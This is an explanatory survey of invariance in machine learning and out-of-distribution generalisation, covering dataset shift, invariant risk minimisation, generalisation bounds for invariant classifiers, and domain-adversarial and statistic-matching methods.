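# Invariance and out-of-distribution generalisation: domains, causes, augmentation and interpolation

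## Distribution shift and the kinds of invariance

A machine learning model is invariant to a change if its output, or some property of its learned features, stays the same when the change is made. The change can be small, such as turning a photograph by a few degrees, or large, such as collecting the data in another country. Researchers study invariance largely because of distribution shift, a difference between the probability distribution of the training data and that of the data the model is later used on. Accuracy on data from a distribution absent from training is called out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation. Researchers have proposed four kinds of invariance as ways to achieve it: invariance across domains, across causal interventions, under data augmentation, and between neighbouring or interpolated examples.

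### Cows on grass, camels on sand

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the problem with a thought experiment. Someone trains a neural network to tell cows from camels, using pictures in which most cows are on green pasture and most camels are in desert. The network then fails on easy pictures of cows on a beach, because associating green with cows was enough to classify the training pictures correctly.

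Real systems make this mistake. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) report that a commercial recognition service labelled a cow on a pasture "cow" with 99% confidence. For a cow on a beach, the top five labels were about water, shore and the absence of people, and none was an animal. For their main experiment, they trained a classifier on pictures from camera traps, fixed cameras that fire when an animal passes, at ten locations in the American Southwest. They tested it on pictures from other days at those locations and from nine new locations in the same region. The error was 20.83% at the old locations and 41.08% at the new ones. The overall mix of species was similar in both groups, so it probably does not explain the gap. Cropping the pictures to the animal lowered both errors, but a gap remained (8.14% against 19.56%), which suggests that scenery is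 only part of the problem. *WildIng* (2026) combines this dataset with photographs from the Serengeti to study shift between continents.

A model f takes an input x, here a photograph, and predicts the label y, here the animal. A loss function ℓ scores each prediction, for instance 0 if right and 1 if wrong. The **risk** of f is its expected loss on a given distribution, E[ℓ(f(X), Y)]. Nobody has the whole distribution, so ordinary training instead minimises the average loss over the n training examples, (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ). This is **empirical risk minimisation** (ERM), and its standard justification assumes that training and test examples come from the same distribution.

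A **domain** is one source or condition of data collection with its own distribution, such as a hospital, a country or a camera. (Causal researchers call this an "environment".) Arjovsky and colleagues imagine two domains for the cows, one in which 80% of them stand on green pasture and one in which 90% do. We can also assume that cows and camels are equally common, that camels stand on sand at the same rates, and that the animal's shape, often blurred or half hidden, gives the right answer in 80% of photographs in every domain, with errors that are independent of the ground. When the two domains are pooled in equal parts, the ground alone gives the right answer 85% of the time, and the lowest error comes from following the ground whenever it disagrees with the shape. On a coast where only 10% of cows stand on grass and 10% of camels on sand, that rule has an accuracy of 10%, while using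 shape alone would still give 80%.

The ground is a **spurious feature**, meaning that it predicts the label in training but its relation to the label changes between domains. The only clue to this in the training data is the difference between 80% and 90%, and Arjovsky and colleagues point out that common practice destroys such clues. The original NIST handwritten digits came from different writers under different conditions. The makers of MNIST, a dataset derived from them, mixed the writers so that the training and test sets would look alike, so nobody can tell from the mixed data which patterns hold for every writer.

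Most of this literature studies domain generalisation, a setting that keeps the training domains separate. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) defines it as training on labelled data from several domains and testing on a new domain from which no data, not even unlabelled inputs, was available. (With unlabelled inputs from the test domain, the problem is domain adaptation.) The paper splits the model into two functions, f(x) = w(φ(x)), where φ computes a **representation**, the features of the input, and w is the final classifier that acts on those features. Without data from the test domain, any method has to assume that something stays the same between it and the training domains, and methods differ in what they assume stays the same.

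### What can shift

Inputs and labels have a joint distribution P(X, Y), and different parts of it can change. Papers have used inconsistent names for these changes. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) collects earlier definitions of "covariate shift", some of which contradict each other. The usage it recommends has since become fairly standard.

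In **covariate shift**, the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes, but the distribution of labels given the input, P(Y | X), stays the same. In the example of Moreno-Torres and colleagues, inputs cluster around −2 and 2 in training and around −1 and 1 in the test data, while a single fixed curve gives the probability of the label at every point. A model that had learned the whole curve correctly would need no adjustment. But real models fit the curve where the training data lie, and if the new inputs fall entirely outside that region, the training data alone give no reason to trust the predictions.

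In **label shift**, the class frequencies P(Y) change, but the distribution of inputs within each class, P(X | Y), stays the same. The survey *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) lists "prior probability shift" and "prevalence shift" as other names for it. In *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) give the example of a pneumonia detector that was trained on data collected before August, with 0.1% pneumonia cases, and flags 5% of patients in January. Pneumonia has become more common, but it looks the same on an X-ray.

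Label shift changes the probability of a label given the input, but only because it changes how common each label is. Suppose that 90% of pneumonia patients cough and 10% of other patients do. At a prevalence of 0.1%, a coughing patient has pneumonia with a probability of about 0.9%. If an outbreak raises the prevalence to 5%, the probability rises to about 32%, even though the rate of coughing in each group is the same. A model that still uses the old probability will miss most of the outbreak. Lipton and colleagues correct for this without making the model invariant. They estimate the new class frequencies from the model's outputs on unlabelled new data and its known pattern of errors, then reweight the training examples. In domain generalisation, this correction can't be made before deployment because there are no new data from which to estimate the frequencies.

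In the third case, the **label for a given input** changes, while the inputs stay as frequent as before. Moreno-Torres and colleagues call this concept shift. The medical survey gives the example of a pattern of patchy opacity on chest X-rays that doctors might have labelled bacterial pneumonia before 2020 and COVID-19 pneumonia afterwards, so that the earlier label would now be wrong for the same image. Moreno-Torres and colleagues considered the problem impossible to solve if the inputs shift at the same time.

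The kind of shift in the cow problem depends on which features the model is given. Given the whole photograph, it is covariate shift, because a cow on a beach is still a cow and beach photographs were rare in training. Given only the colour of the ground, the label's probability changes from domain to domain. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations (2019)* makes the general point that covariate shift can hold for the inputs X but not for the features φ(X). Discarding part of the input can turn a mild kind of shift into a severe one, so it matters which features a method keeps.

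### Three properties with one name

Papers on this subject use "invariance" for at least three different properties.

*Invariance to a transformation* means f(Tx) = f(x) for every input x, where T is an operation on inputs, such as a rotation, and f is either the whole model or only its features. The definition does not involve domains. T is usually limited in magnitude. In *Predicting Out-of-Domain Generalization with Neighborhood Invariance*, Ng, Hulkund and colleagues (2023) allow only transformations below a set magnitude, for instance rotations of less than 30 degrees. They also require that the label still make sense after the transformation, which rules out mirroring most handwritten digits.

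A representation φ is *domain-invariant* if the distribution of its features, P(φ(X)), is the same in every domain. This definition does not use the labels.

An *invariant predictor* uses features φ(X) for which P(Y | φ(X)), the distribution of the label given the features, is the same in every domain. Arjovsky and colleagues define it by requiring that a single classifier w on top of φ be optimal in every domain. For the usual losses (squared error and cross-entropy), they show that this holds exactly when the average label given the features is the same across domains, wherever the domains' features overlap. With two classes, the average label is the probability of one of them, so the two definitions agree.

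These properties can easily hold without one another. In a variant of the earlier example, the two domains are still half cows and half camels, but the animal is now clearly visible in every photograph. A fence appears in 60% of cow pictures and 20% of camel pictures in the first domain, and in 90% of cow pictures and 60% of camel pictures in the second. The transformation T repaints the ground, swapping grass and sand, and leaves the rest of the picture unchanged.

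| Feature | Unchanged by repainting? | Same distribution in both domains? | Same probability of "cow" given the feature? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour of the ground | No | Yes (half grass, half sand) | No (80% and 90% on grass) |
| Presence of a fence | Yes | No (40% and 75% of pictures) | No (75% and 60% with a fence) |
| The whole photograph | No | No (cows on grass are 40% and 45% of pictures) | Yes |
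| Shape of the animal | Yes | Yes (half cows, half camels) | Yes |

Each of the first three features has exactly one of the properties. The colour of the ground is the worrying case, because its distribution matches perfectly and yet it is the feature that misleads the classifier. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019) constructed an extreme version in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*. In their example, the features have identical distributions in two domains, but every label is reversed between them.

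Only the animal's shape has all three, and only because the domains contain the same proportion of cows. If a third domain contained 80% cows, shape would still be a perfect guide to the animal, but its distribution would no longer match that of the other domains. A method that requires the distributions to match would therefore penalise the best feature. Arjovsky and colleagues make the same point with a numerical example in which a cause of the label varies more widely in one environment than in another, while the rule from cause to label stays the same.

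Invariance is also useless by itself. A feature with the same value for every photograph is unchanged by repainting and has the same distribution in every domain. If the classes are equally common in every domain, its relation to the label is constant too, but it carries no information about the animal. Every serious method therefore combines invariance with accuracy on the training data, and has to set a trade-off between them.

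### From whole domains to single inputs

The four kinds of invariance correspond only roughly to these definitions. Methods for invariance across domains mostly look for features with matching distributions. Methods for causal invariance, of which invariant risk minimisation is the best known, look for an invariant predictor, on the assumption that the relation between a cause and its effect stays the same when other parts of the system change. Data augmentation trains a model on transformed copies of examples with their original labels, which encourages invariance to a transformation. Interpolation fits none of the three definitions exactly. Its best-known form, mixup, averages two inputs and their labels with the same weights and trains on the result, so the output should change smoothly between examples rather than stay fixed.

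The grouping comes from the related-work section of the paper by Ng and colleagues, who order invariances by scale. The largest scale covers models trained on a very wide range of data and domains. The next covers models that are invariant across domains or interventions. The smallest covers local invariances, which hold under augmentations, under small changes of the input, between similar neighbours, and along the line between two points. Their own work is at the local scale and measures how consistently a classifier labels transformed copies of one input.

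Of the four, only augmentation and interpolation act locally, on a single input or between two, and they need no record of which domain an example came from. Anyone can check invariance to a rotation on one unlabelled photograph. Checking that features match across domains requires samples from at least two domains, and checking for an invariant predictor also requires labels. But augmentation requires somebody to choose the transformation. Arjovsky and colleagues describe augmentation as a way to enforce *known* invariances, and present their own method as a way to discover *unknown* ones from differences between environments. In the cow example, repainting the ground would work very well as an augmentation, but someone would first have to suspect that the model was relying on the ground.

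In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, a position paper on interpretability (the study of the mechanisms inside models), Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) turn this grouping into a list of four invariances and make a stronger claim about them. In a passage on predicting behaviour on unfamiliar data, they write that prior work has shown that invariance to domain changes, causal interventions, data augmentation and local interpolations improves generalisation under distribution shift, and they cite one paper for each. They run no experiment on the question, which is reasonable in a position paper, so the claim rests on the citations.

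Ng and colleagues had been more cautious, writing only that the local invariances had improved "model generalization", which can simply mean accuracy on more data of the same kind. The paper that Lee and colleagues cite for interpolation appears in the earlier list under similar neighbours, and its title describes a method for semi-supervised learning, which means learning with few labels. A method can do that very well and still fail when the distribution shifts. The claim needs a separate test for each kind of invariance, on data from a distribution left out of training.

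## Why ignoring a transformation can lower error

The best-developed theory of invariance concerns transformations of single inputs. It starts from the observation that a network needs examples of every letter in every orientation if it treats each orientation as a separate pattern, but needs each letter in only one orientation if its output stays the same under rotation.

Sokolić, Giryes and colleagues (2016), in *Generalization Error of Invariant Classifiers*, turned this idea into a bound on the **generalisation error**, the absolute difference between a model's average loss on its training examples and its expected loss on the distribution they came from. A bad model can have a small generalisation error if it does equally badly on both. But large networks often classify their training examples almost perfectly, and then the generalisation error is close to the error on new data from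 the same distribution.

### The argument in four premises

1. Every input is a transformed version of some basic input. If X₀ is the set of basic inputs (the *base space*) and 𝒯 is a finite set of transformations, the full input space X consists of all T(x) with x in X₀ and T in 𝒯. For letters, X₀ could be the upright letters and 𝒯 a set of rotations.
2. The transformations do not change the label.
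3. The classifier gives exactly the same output for every transformed version of a basic input.
4. The more distinct regions the inputs occupy, the more training examples a classifier needs.

The size of the base space, rather than that of the whole input space, therefore determines how much data an invariant classifier needs.

The premise that the transformation preserves the labels depends on the task, and no theorem can establish it. For handwritten digits, it fails at large rotation angles, because a 6 turned by 180 degrees is a 9. The premise about regions is mathematical, and Sokolić and colleagues make it precise with covering numbers.

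### Covering numbers

A greyscale picture of 16 × 16 pixels is a list of 256 brightness values, so it is a point in a 256-dimensional space. The distance between two points measures how much the two pictures differ. The **covering number** N(X; ε) of a set X is the smallest number of balls of radius ε that together contain all of X. With ε = 0.05, ten balls cover a line one unit long, but a square with sides of one unit needs more than 100 and a cube more than 1,000.

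The bound requires the classifier to be *stable*, meaning that moving an input by some distance changes the list of class scores by at most that distance. For every training example, the correct class must also score higher than all others by a margin that grows with a number γ. An input close enough to a training example then gets the same class as that example. If balls of radius γ/2 cover the input space, each training example determines the predicted class throughout its ball.

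Suppose there are C classes and m independent training examples, with a loss of 0 or 1 for each prediction. Then with a probability of at least 1 − δ, the generalisation error is at most

√(2 ln 2 · C · N(X; γ/2) / m) + √(2 ln(1/δ) / m).

For an invariant classifier, Sokolić and colleagues prove the same bound with N(X₀; γ/2) in place of N(X; γ/2). This substitution works because a training example now determines the predicted class throughout its own ball and every transformed copy of that ball.

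They also give conditions under which the base space needs at least |𝒯| times fewer balls, where |𝒯| is the number of transformations. The conditions are that any two different transformations send basic inputs to points more than γ apart, and that no transformation brings two basic inputs closer together. The covering term then falls by a factor of at least √|𝒯|.

### Thirty-six rotations

Suppose that the inputs are pictures of shapes, each in 36 orientations 10 degrees apart, and that rotation preserves the distances between pictures. There are two classes, 100 balls cover the upright shapes, and the training set has 10,000 examples. With δ = 0.05, the formula gives the following values.

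| | Ordinary classifier | Rotation-invariant classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Balls needed | 3,600 | 100 |
| Cells (one per ball and class) | 7,200 | 200 |
| Covering term | 1.00 | 0.17 |
| Confidence term | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Bound on the generalisation error | 1.02 | 0.19 |

Two error rates can't differ by more than 1, so the bound for the ordinary classifier guarantees nothing. The bound for the invariant classifier guarantees that the error on new data is within 19 percentage points of the training error. Invariance reduces the covering term by a factor of 6, the square root of 36. The ordinary classifier would need 360,000 examples to make its covering term as small.

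The saving depends on the shapes. The 36 orientations of a square produce only nine different pictures, so if all the shapes were squares, the factor would be 3. If they were all circles, there would be no saving. The saving also depends on the margin. If a turn of 10 degrees moves a picture by less than γ, neighbouring orientations can share balls, and an ordinary stable classifier already handles such small turns.

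Sokolić and colleagues tested the prediction on handwritten digits from MNIST, with 2, 4 or 8 evenly spaced rotations and between 1,000 and 50,000 training examples. They compared a conventional network with one that averages over the rotated copies of its input. The invariant network was more accurate in every case, and its advantage was largest with little data. The ratios between the two generalisation errors roughly followed √|𝒯|, though the conventional network did worse than predicted on small training sets and better on large ones. Sokolić and colleagues conjecture that it learns to be partly invariant when it has enough examples. When they replaced each digit with the average of its rotated copies, which looks the same under each rotation, the invariant network's advantage disappeared.

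### An exact gain

Lowering an upper bound on error does not prove that the error falls, because the ordinary model's error may already be far below its own bound. Elesedy and Zaidi (2021) raise this objection to Sokolić and colleagues, among others, in *Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Equivariant Models*. The bounds do not rule out the possibility that ordinary training might find a nearly invariant predictor anyway. Elesedy and Zaidi therefore calculate the benefit exactly in the simple case of linear regression.

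In their setting, the label is a weighted sum of d independent, normally distributed inputs of equal variance, plus noise of variance σ². The transformations form a *group*, which means that undoing one of them, or applying two in a row, gives another transformation in the set. (Rotations by multiples of 10 degrees form a group. Ng and colleagues' rotations of less than 30 degrees do not, because two turns of 20 degrees make 40.) The transformations preserve distances and leave the weighted sum unchanged. Elesedy and Zaidi fit the weights to n examples by least squares, then average the fitted predictor over the whole group, which makes it invariant. If n > d + 1, averaging lowers the expected squared error on new data by exactly

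σ² · dim A / (n − d − 1),

where dim A is the number of independent directions in the space of weights that averaging removes.

The proof is similar to Pythagoras' theorem. Any predictor is the sum of its average over the group of transformations and a remainder. The true function does not change under these transformations, so the remainder can only be error. If the input distribution does not change either, the remainder is uncorrelated with every invariant function, and removing it lowers the mean squared error by exactly the remainder's mean square. This part of the argument holds for any predictor, including a neural network.

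For example, suppose ten interchangeable sensors each give a reading, the label depends only on their sum, and there are 31 training examples. Ordinary least squares then has an expected error of 0.5σ² on top of the noise. An invariant predictor gives every sensor the same weight, so averaging the fitted predictor over all permutations removes nine of the ten directions and lowers the error by 0.45σ², to 0.05σ². If the symmetry were instead that flipping the sign of one reading does not matter, averaging would remove one direction and lower the error by only 0.05σ². The first gain is only nine times the second, although the permutation group has 3,628,800 elements and the sign-flip group has two. In linear regression, the size of the group affects the benefit only through the number of weights the symmetry fixes.

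Tahmasebi and Jegelka (2023), in *The Exact Sample Complexity Gain from Invariances for Kernel Regression*, reach a result closer to the covering argument. They study kernel ridge regression, which predicts from similarities to the training examples, when the true function is smooth and the inputs lie on a compact manifold (a bounded, possibly curved space). The lowest worst-case error that any method can achieve is proportional to

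(σ² · V / n)^(s / (s + d/2)).

Here V and d are the volume and dimension of the input space after every input has been merged with its transformed copies, and s measures the function's smoothness. Merging 36 rotations divides V by 36, which has the same effect as having 36 times as many examples, as in the covering bound. If rotations by any angle are allowed, merging can also lower d by one, so the error falls faster as the number of examples grows. *On the Sample Complexity of Learning under Invariance and Geometric Stability* (2021) notes that for finite groups, the gain can be smaller than the size of the group when examples are limited, and reaches that size only in the limit of infinitely many examples.

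| | Sokolić and colleagues | Elesedy and Zaidi | Tahmasebi and Jegelka |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Stable classifier with a margin | Linear regression | Kernel ridge regression |
| Transformations | Any finite set that moves inputs far enough apart | Compact group that preserves distances | Compact group, finite or continuous |
| Main assumption about the data | Inputs split into a base space and transformations | Normal inputs, equally likely after transformation | Smooth invariant target on a compact manifold |
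| Gain | Upper bound falls by √\|𝒯\| | Exact fall in expected error | Like \|𝒯\| times as many examples, for a finite group |
| Test data | Training distribution | Training distribution | Training distribution |

Elesedy and Zaidi's assumption that transformed inputs are as common as the originals is often false. Beck and Ochs (2025), in *Symmetries in PAC-Bayesian Learning*, give the example of a full cup of water, which is rarely upside down. They prove generalisation bounds that don't need this assumption. The bounds also cover unlimited translations, which earlier theory left out because no uniform distribution over them exists.

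*To Augment or Not to Augment?* (2025) shows that when inputs are not symmetric, averaging a fitted linear model over the transformation can make it worse. Suppose that swapping two inputs does not change the label, but one has a variance of 100 and the other a variance of 1. Least squares estimates the weight of the low-variance input badly, which does little harm because that input hardly varies. Averaging the two weights transfers half of that mistake to the high-variance input. By the paper's formula, the excess error becomes nearly 13 times that of ordinary regression. Training on transformed copies from the start still helps here, as long as there are enough examples to determine the weights.

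*The geometry of invariant learning* (Bouyahia, LeBlanc and Marchand, 2026) describes a related trade-off for augmentation. Its bound has one term for the distance between the original and the augmented data, one for how strongly the model depends on its particular training examples, and one for the model's sensitivity to the choice of augmentation. All three depend on the "group diameter", the farthest a transformation can move an input. Large transformations make the model depend less on individual examples, but they also move the training data away from the original distribution. The bound applies to risk on that original distribution, so even this recent theory does not address distribution shift.

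### When the test data come from elsewhere

To get from these results to OOD accuracy, the argument needs another premise, namely that the shift consists of transformations the model ignores. With that premise, the proof takes one line. Let D be the training distribution, and let T(D) be the distribution that results from applying T to every input and keeping its label. If a classifier h satisfies h(T(x)) = h(x), then

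err(h, T(D)) = Pr[h(T(x)) ≠ y] = Pr[h(x) ≠ y] = err(h, D).

This doesn't require covering numbers or a group, and it still works if a different transformation affects each example. But it covers only shifts of this form. A rotation-invariant classifier that relies on green ground to recognise cows will keep its accuracy on tilted photographs but still fail on photographs of cows on a beach.

A model can also have equal error on seen and unseen transformations without having low error. *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (2026) studies equivariant models, whose output changes in step with the input, for example by turning when the input turns. Their error is exactly as large on unseen transformations as on seen ones, even before training, when the model is useless. Models without the built-in symmetry had errors 13 to 157 times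 as large on the unseen transformations. On one three-dimensional task, however, the equivariant model's squared error was still about 43% of the error from always predicting "no change".

Many networks learn an invariance from examples and satisfy it only approximately. *LieAugmenter* (2025) extends the one-line proof to such models. If the loss changes gradually with the prediction, the model's inconsistency limits the extra risk under a transformation. Inconsistency is the average difference between the model's prediction for the transformed input and the prediction it would give if it were perfectly consistent. It can be measured without labels, which helps explain why researchers are interested in using measured invariance to predict accuracy on new data.

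A learned invariance may also fail to carry over to unfamiliar inputs. In *Domain Generalization in Robust Invariant Representation*, Gupta, Gupta and colleagues (2023) trained a rotation-invariant model on some classes of MNIST and tested it on the others. They also trained it on digits and tested it on pictures of clothing, and vice versa. The model was good at deciding whether two pictures showed the same object, even across datasets, but each matching pair consisted of a picture and a rotated copy of it. The experiment therefore supports the claim that invariance can transfer, but leaves open whether accuracy on an ordinary classification task would transfer with it. According to *Latent Equivariant Operators for Robust Object Recognition* (2026), the best results require training transformations to cover the whole range found at test time, although its own method aims to work beyond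 the range seen in training.

### A guarantee for transformed distributions

Montasser, Shao and Abbe (2024), in *Transformation-Invariant Learning and Theoretical Guarantees for OOD Generalization*, build the extra premise into the definition of the problem. Training examples come from one distribution D. The distributions that the model may meet later are T(D), for every T in a collection 𝒯, and the labels stay the same. The aim is a classifier with a low error on the worst of them. If OPT is the lowest worst-case error that any classifier in a class H can achieve, the learned classifier ĥ should satisfy

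err(ĥ, T(D)) ≤ OPT + ε for every T in 𝒯.

Their learning rule applies every transformation to the training set and picks the classifier whose highest error across the resulting copies is lowest. In the first cow example, a classifier that uses the ground is wrong on 15% of the pooled pictures and one that uses the animal's shape is wrong on 20%, so minimising ordinary training error selects the ground classifier. If 𝒯 contains the repainting that swaps grass and sand, the ground classifier is wrong on 85% of the repainted pictures, while the shape classifier is still wrong on 20%. The learning rule therefore picks the shape classifier. The rule only requires a classifier to do well on each transformed distribution, not to be exactly invariant.

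The main theorem gives the number of examples this takes. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, the rule succeeds if the number of training examples is of the order of

(vc(H∘𝒯) + log(1/δ)) / ε².

The VC dimension, vc, of a class of classifiers is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way, and it measures how flexible the class is. H∘𝒯 is the class formed by applying a transformation from 𝒯 and then a classifier from H. Halving the tolerance ε takes about four times as many examples, and a richer set of transformations can increase the number needed.

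The number of extra examples needed varies enormously. For a finite collection of transformations 𝒯, it grows only with the logarithm of |𝒯|, so 36 rotations add few. Learning 36 arbitrary distributions equally well would instead require a number of examples that grows in proportion to 36. Montasser and colleagues attribute the difference to the extra information that comes from knowing the rotations, which lets a learner generate all 36 versions of a picture from one original. At the other extreme, they construct a class H with a VC dimension of 1 for which vc(H∘𝒯) is arbitrarily large. Any method that must choose its classifier from H then needs a number of examples that grows with vc(H∘𝒯).

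Linear transformations, which include rotations, translations and masking of an image's pixels, do not increase the VC dimension if the classifier begins with an arbitrary linear layer. A linear transformation followed by a linear layer is another linear layer, so H already contains the combination. Montasser and colleagues also apply this argument to convolutional networks. This seems less justified, since a convolution uses the same weights at every position, and a rotation followed by a convolution is generally not a convolution.

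In the earlier results, invariance reduced the data needed for a fixed goal. Montasser and colleagues instead set a harder goal, accuracy on every transformed distribution, and ask how much more data it requires. They also drop the assumption that the transformations form a group.

Computation can be a bigger obstacle than data. If some classifier in H makes no errors under any transformation, ordinary training on all the transformed copies is enough. Otherwise, ordinary training minimises the average error over the transformations, which can be low even when the error on one of them is very high. Montasser and colleagues propose training repeatedly, each time giving more weight to the transformations with high error, and choosing at random among the resulting classifiers. Their analysis uses 8 ln|𝒯| / ε² rounds, which is almost 2,900 complete training runs for 36 rotations and ε = 0.1.

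Their only experiment does not test the guarantee under a real shift. They train small networks on functions such as parity (whether the number of −1s in a string is odd or even), using random reorderings of the string as transformations. But the strings come from a uniform distribution, and reordering them leaves that distribution unchanged. Good results would support the classical benefit, that invariance reduces the number of training examples needed.

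### Choosing the collection of transformations

Montasser and colleagues point out that under mild conditions some transformation turns any distribution of inputs into any other, so in principle a rich enough collection of transformations covers every covariate shift. But such a collection also contains maps that turn pictures of cows into pictures of camels while keeping the label "cow". If one map exchanges the two animals completely, any classifier that is right about the original pictures is wrong about the exchanged ones, and its worst-case error is at least 50%. Because the guarantee is only relative to OPT, it is not useful in this case.

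Less extreme collections of transformations can cause the same problem. In an example from the paper, one classifier has errors of 1%, 1% and 49% under three transformations, and another has 49% under all three. Both have a worst-case error of 49%, so the rule may choose the second. For cases where nobody knows which transformations matter, Montasser and colleagues therefore propose choosing the classifier that achieves a low error on as many of them as possible. This alternative would favour the first classifier here, but it gives no protection if later data come from the third transformation.

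Training data can reveal some wrong choices of invariance. If a transformation turns one training input into another with a different label, no invariant classifier can get both right. *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance* (2023) derives lower bounds on error from such conflicts. In its two-class experiment with evenly distributed data, an invariant model's error must be at least half the proportion of inputs that the transformation pairs with an input of the other class.

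For OOD accuracy, however, the important transformations are often those that produce inputs absent from training. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Equivariant Models in Domains with Latent Symmetry* (2022) calls equivariance to such transformations "extrinsic". It does not directly conflict with the training labels, and the paper hypothesises that it may even help learning, but the 2023 work constructs data on which it hurts. The training set contains no labels for the transformed inputs, so the knowledge that their labels stay the same has to come from another source. A theorem on causal invariant transformations, which change only the parts of an input that do not cause its label, approaches this problem through causality.

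## Features with the same distribution in every domain

The training data may show which features differ between domains, even when nobody can name the transformation that turns one domain into another. A domain-invariant representation leaves those differences out. A classifier that uses it receives the same distribution of features in a new hospital or country as in the old ones, and researchers hope it will be just as accurate there. They first developed this idea for domain adaptation, where unlabelled inputs from the test domain are available during training.

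### A bound on the error in a new domain

In *A theory of learning from different domains*, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010) asked when a classifier trained in one domain, A, will do well in another, B. One of their examples is a spam filter trained on existing users' email and applied to a new user's. Their bound on the error in B has three terms.

One is the error in A. Another is a divergence between the inputs of the two domains. The obvious measure is the largest difference between the probabilities that A and B give to any set of inputs, but no finite sample is enough to estimate it accurately for arbitrary distributions. It also includes differences that could never affect the classifiers under consideration. Ben-David and colleagues therefore look only at sets on which two classifiers from the chosen class H disagree:

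d(A, B) = 2 · sup |Pr_A[h(X) ≠ h′(X)] − Pr_B[h(X) ≠ h′(X)]|, over all h and h′ in H.

The remaining term, λ, is the lowest value of err_A(h) + err_B(h) that any single classifier in H can achieve. For the spam filter, λ is small if users mostly agree on what counts as spam and H contains a rule close to their shared view. For every h in H,

err_B(h) ≤ err_A(h) + ½ d(A, B) + λ.

The proof compares h with the best joint classifier, h*. In domain B, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. By the definition of d, their disagreement rate in B exceeds their rate in A by at most ½ d(A, B). In A, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate there is at most err_A(h) + err_A(h*). Adding these terms gives the bound, because the errors of h* in A and B sum to λ.

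Measuring the divergence takes only unlabelled inputs. A simpler version uses the predictions of single classifiers instead of disagreements between pairs, and we can estimate it by training a classifier to tell the domains apart. If the best such classifier has an error rate of e on equal numbers of inputs from A and B, the divergence is 2(1 − 2e). It is 0 if the classifier can only guess and 2 if it is never wrong. This suggests finding features from which no classifier can identify the domain, then training the label classifier on them in the usual way.

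The recipe ignores λ, which depends on the features and can't be measured without labels from B. In the first cow example, half of the training pictures show grass. The same is true on the coast if cows and camels are equally common there, so the colour of the ground has a divergence of 0. The rule "grass means cow" is wrong on 15% of the pooled training pictures and 90% of the coastal ones. Among rules that use only the ground, the opposite rule has the lowest combined error, 85% plus 10%, so λ is 0.95. The bound on the coastal error of "grass means cow" is therefore 0.15 + 0 + 0.95 = 1.10, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 1.

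Matching the features can create this problem. In the label-reversal example from Zhao and colleagues, inputs in A are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and those above −½ are labelled 1. Inputs in B are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and those below 1½ are labelled 1. The rule "1 if x is between −½ and 1½" makes no errors in either domain, so λ is 0. Shifting both ranges onto the interval from 0 to 1 makes the distributions identical, but every point now has opposite labels in A and B. Any classifier is wrong about each point in exactly one domain, so λ rises to 1.

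### Training against a domain classifier

The best-known method based on this recipe is the domain-adversarial neural network (DANN) of Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*. It adds a domain classifier to the usual feature extractor and label classifier. Each training step works as follows:

1. The feature extractor computes φ(x) for a labelled example from A and an unlabelled one from B.
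2. The label classifier predicts the label of the example from A, and the domain classifier predicts the domain of both.
3. The weights of the label classifier change so as to reduce the label loss.
4. The weights of the domain classifier change so as to reduce the domain loss.
5. The weights of the feature extractor change so as to reduce the label loss and *increase* the domain loss.

The whole procedure looks for a saddle point of

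E = L_label − β · L_domain,

which is a minimum over the feature extractor and label classifier and a maximum over the domain classifier. The weight β sets the trade-off between accuracy in A and invariance. Ganin and colleagues implement the last step with a *gradient reversal layer* between the features and the domain classifier. The layer passes the features on unchanged, but reverses the sign of the gradient on its way back to the feature extractor. Standard training software can then do the rest.

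The paper's simplest test of DANN uses points in the plane that form two interlocking half-moons, one for each class. The second domain contains the same shapes rotated by 35 degrees, without labels. An ordinary network with 15 hidden units misclassified some of the rotated points, while DANN classified all of them correctly. The classes were equally common in both domains, which is important.

Ganin and colleagues justify DANN with an earlier form of the bound, which uses the simpler divergence and comes from *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation* by Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues. They note that the guarantee holds only if the domain classifier can represent every function that the label classifier can. In practice, a high domain loss can also mean that the domain classifier is too weak or hasn't kept up with the changing features, so a new classifier trained on the finished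 features might still identify the domain.

In domain generalisation, no inputs from B are available, so researchers train the domain classifier to tell the training domains apart. This can make the features invariant across those domains, but the bound depends on the divergence from B, which nobody can estimate before seeing B. Researchers also have to assume that the invariance will extend to a new domain.

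### Matching statistics directly

Other methods replace the domain classifier with a formula for the difference between two sets of features. CORAL, short for correlation alignment, compares covariance matrices, which record how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. For d features with covariance matrices C_A and C_B, the loss in *Deep CORAL* (2016) is

L_CORAL = ‖C_A − C_B‖² / (4d²),

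where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. If every feature in B were 5 units higher than in A, this loss would be 0, although a domain classifier might separate the domains perfectly. The version used in domain generalisation also penalises differences in the means, according to Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2022), in *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*. Even then, two distributions can have the same means and covariances but different shapes.

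The *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) can detect such differences. It uses a kernel k, a function that measures the similarity of two feature vectors. If Z and Z′ are independent draws from the features in A, and W and W′ from those in B, then

MMD² = E[k(Z, Z′)] + E[k(W, W′)] − 2 E[k(Z, W)].

The first two terms measure the average similarity within each domain, and the last measures it between domains. With a Gaussian kernel, MMD is 0 only if the distributions are identical. If k is the ordinary dot product, MMD compares only the means.

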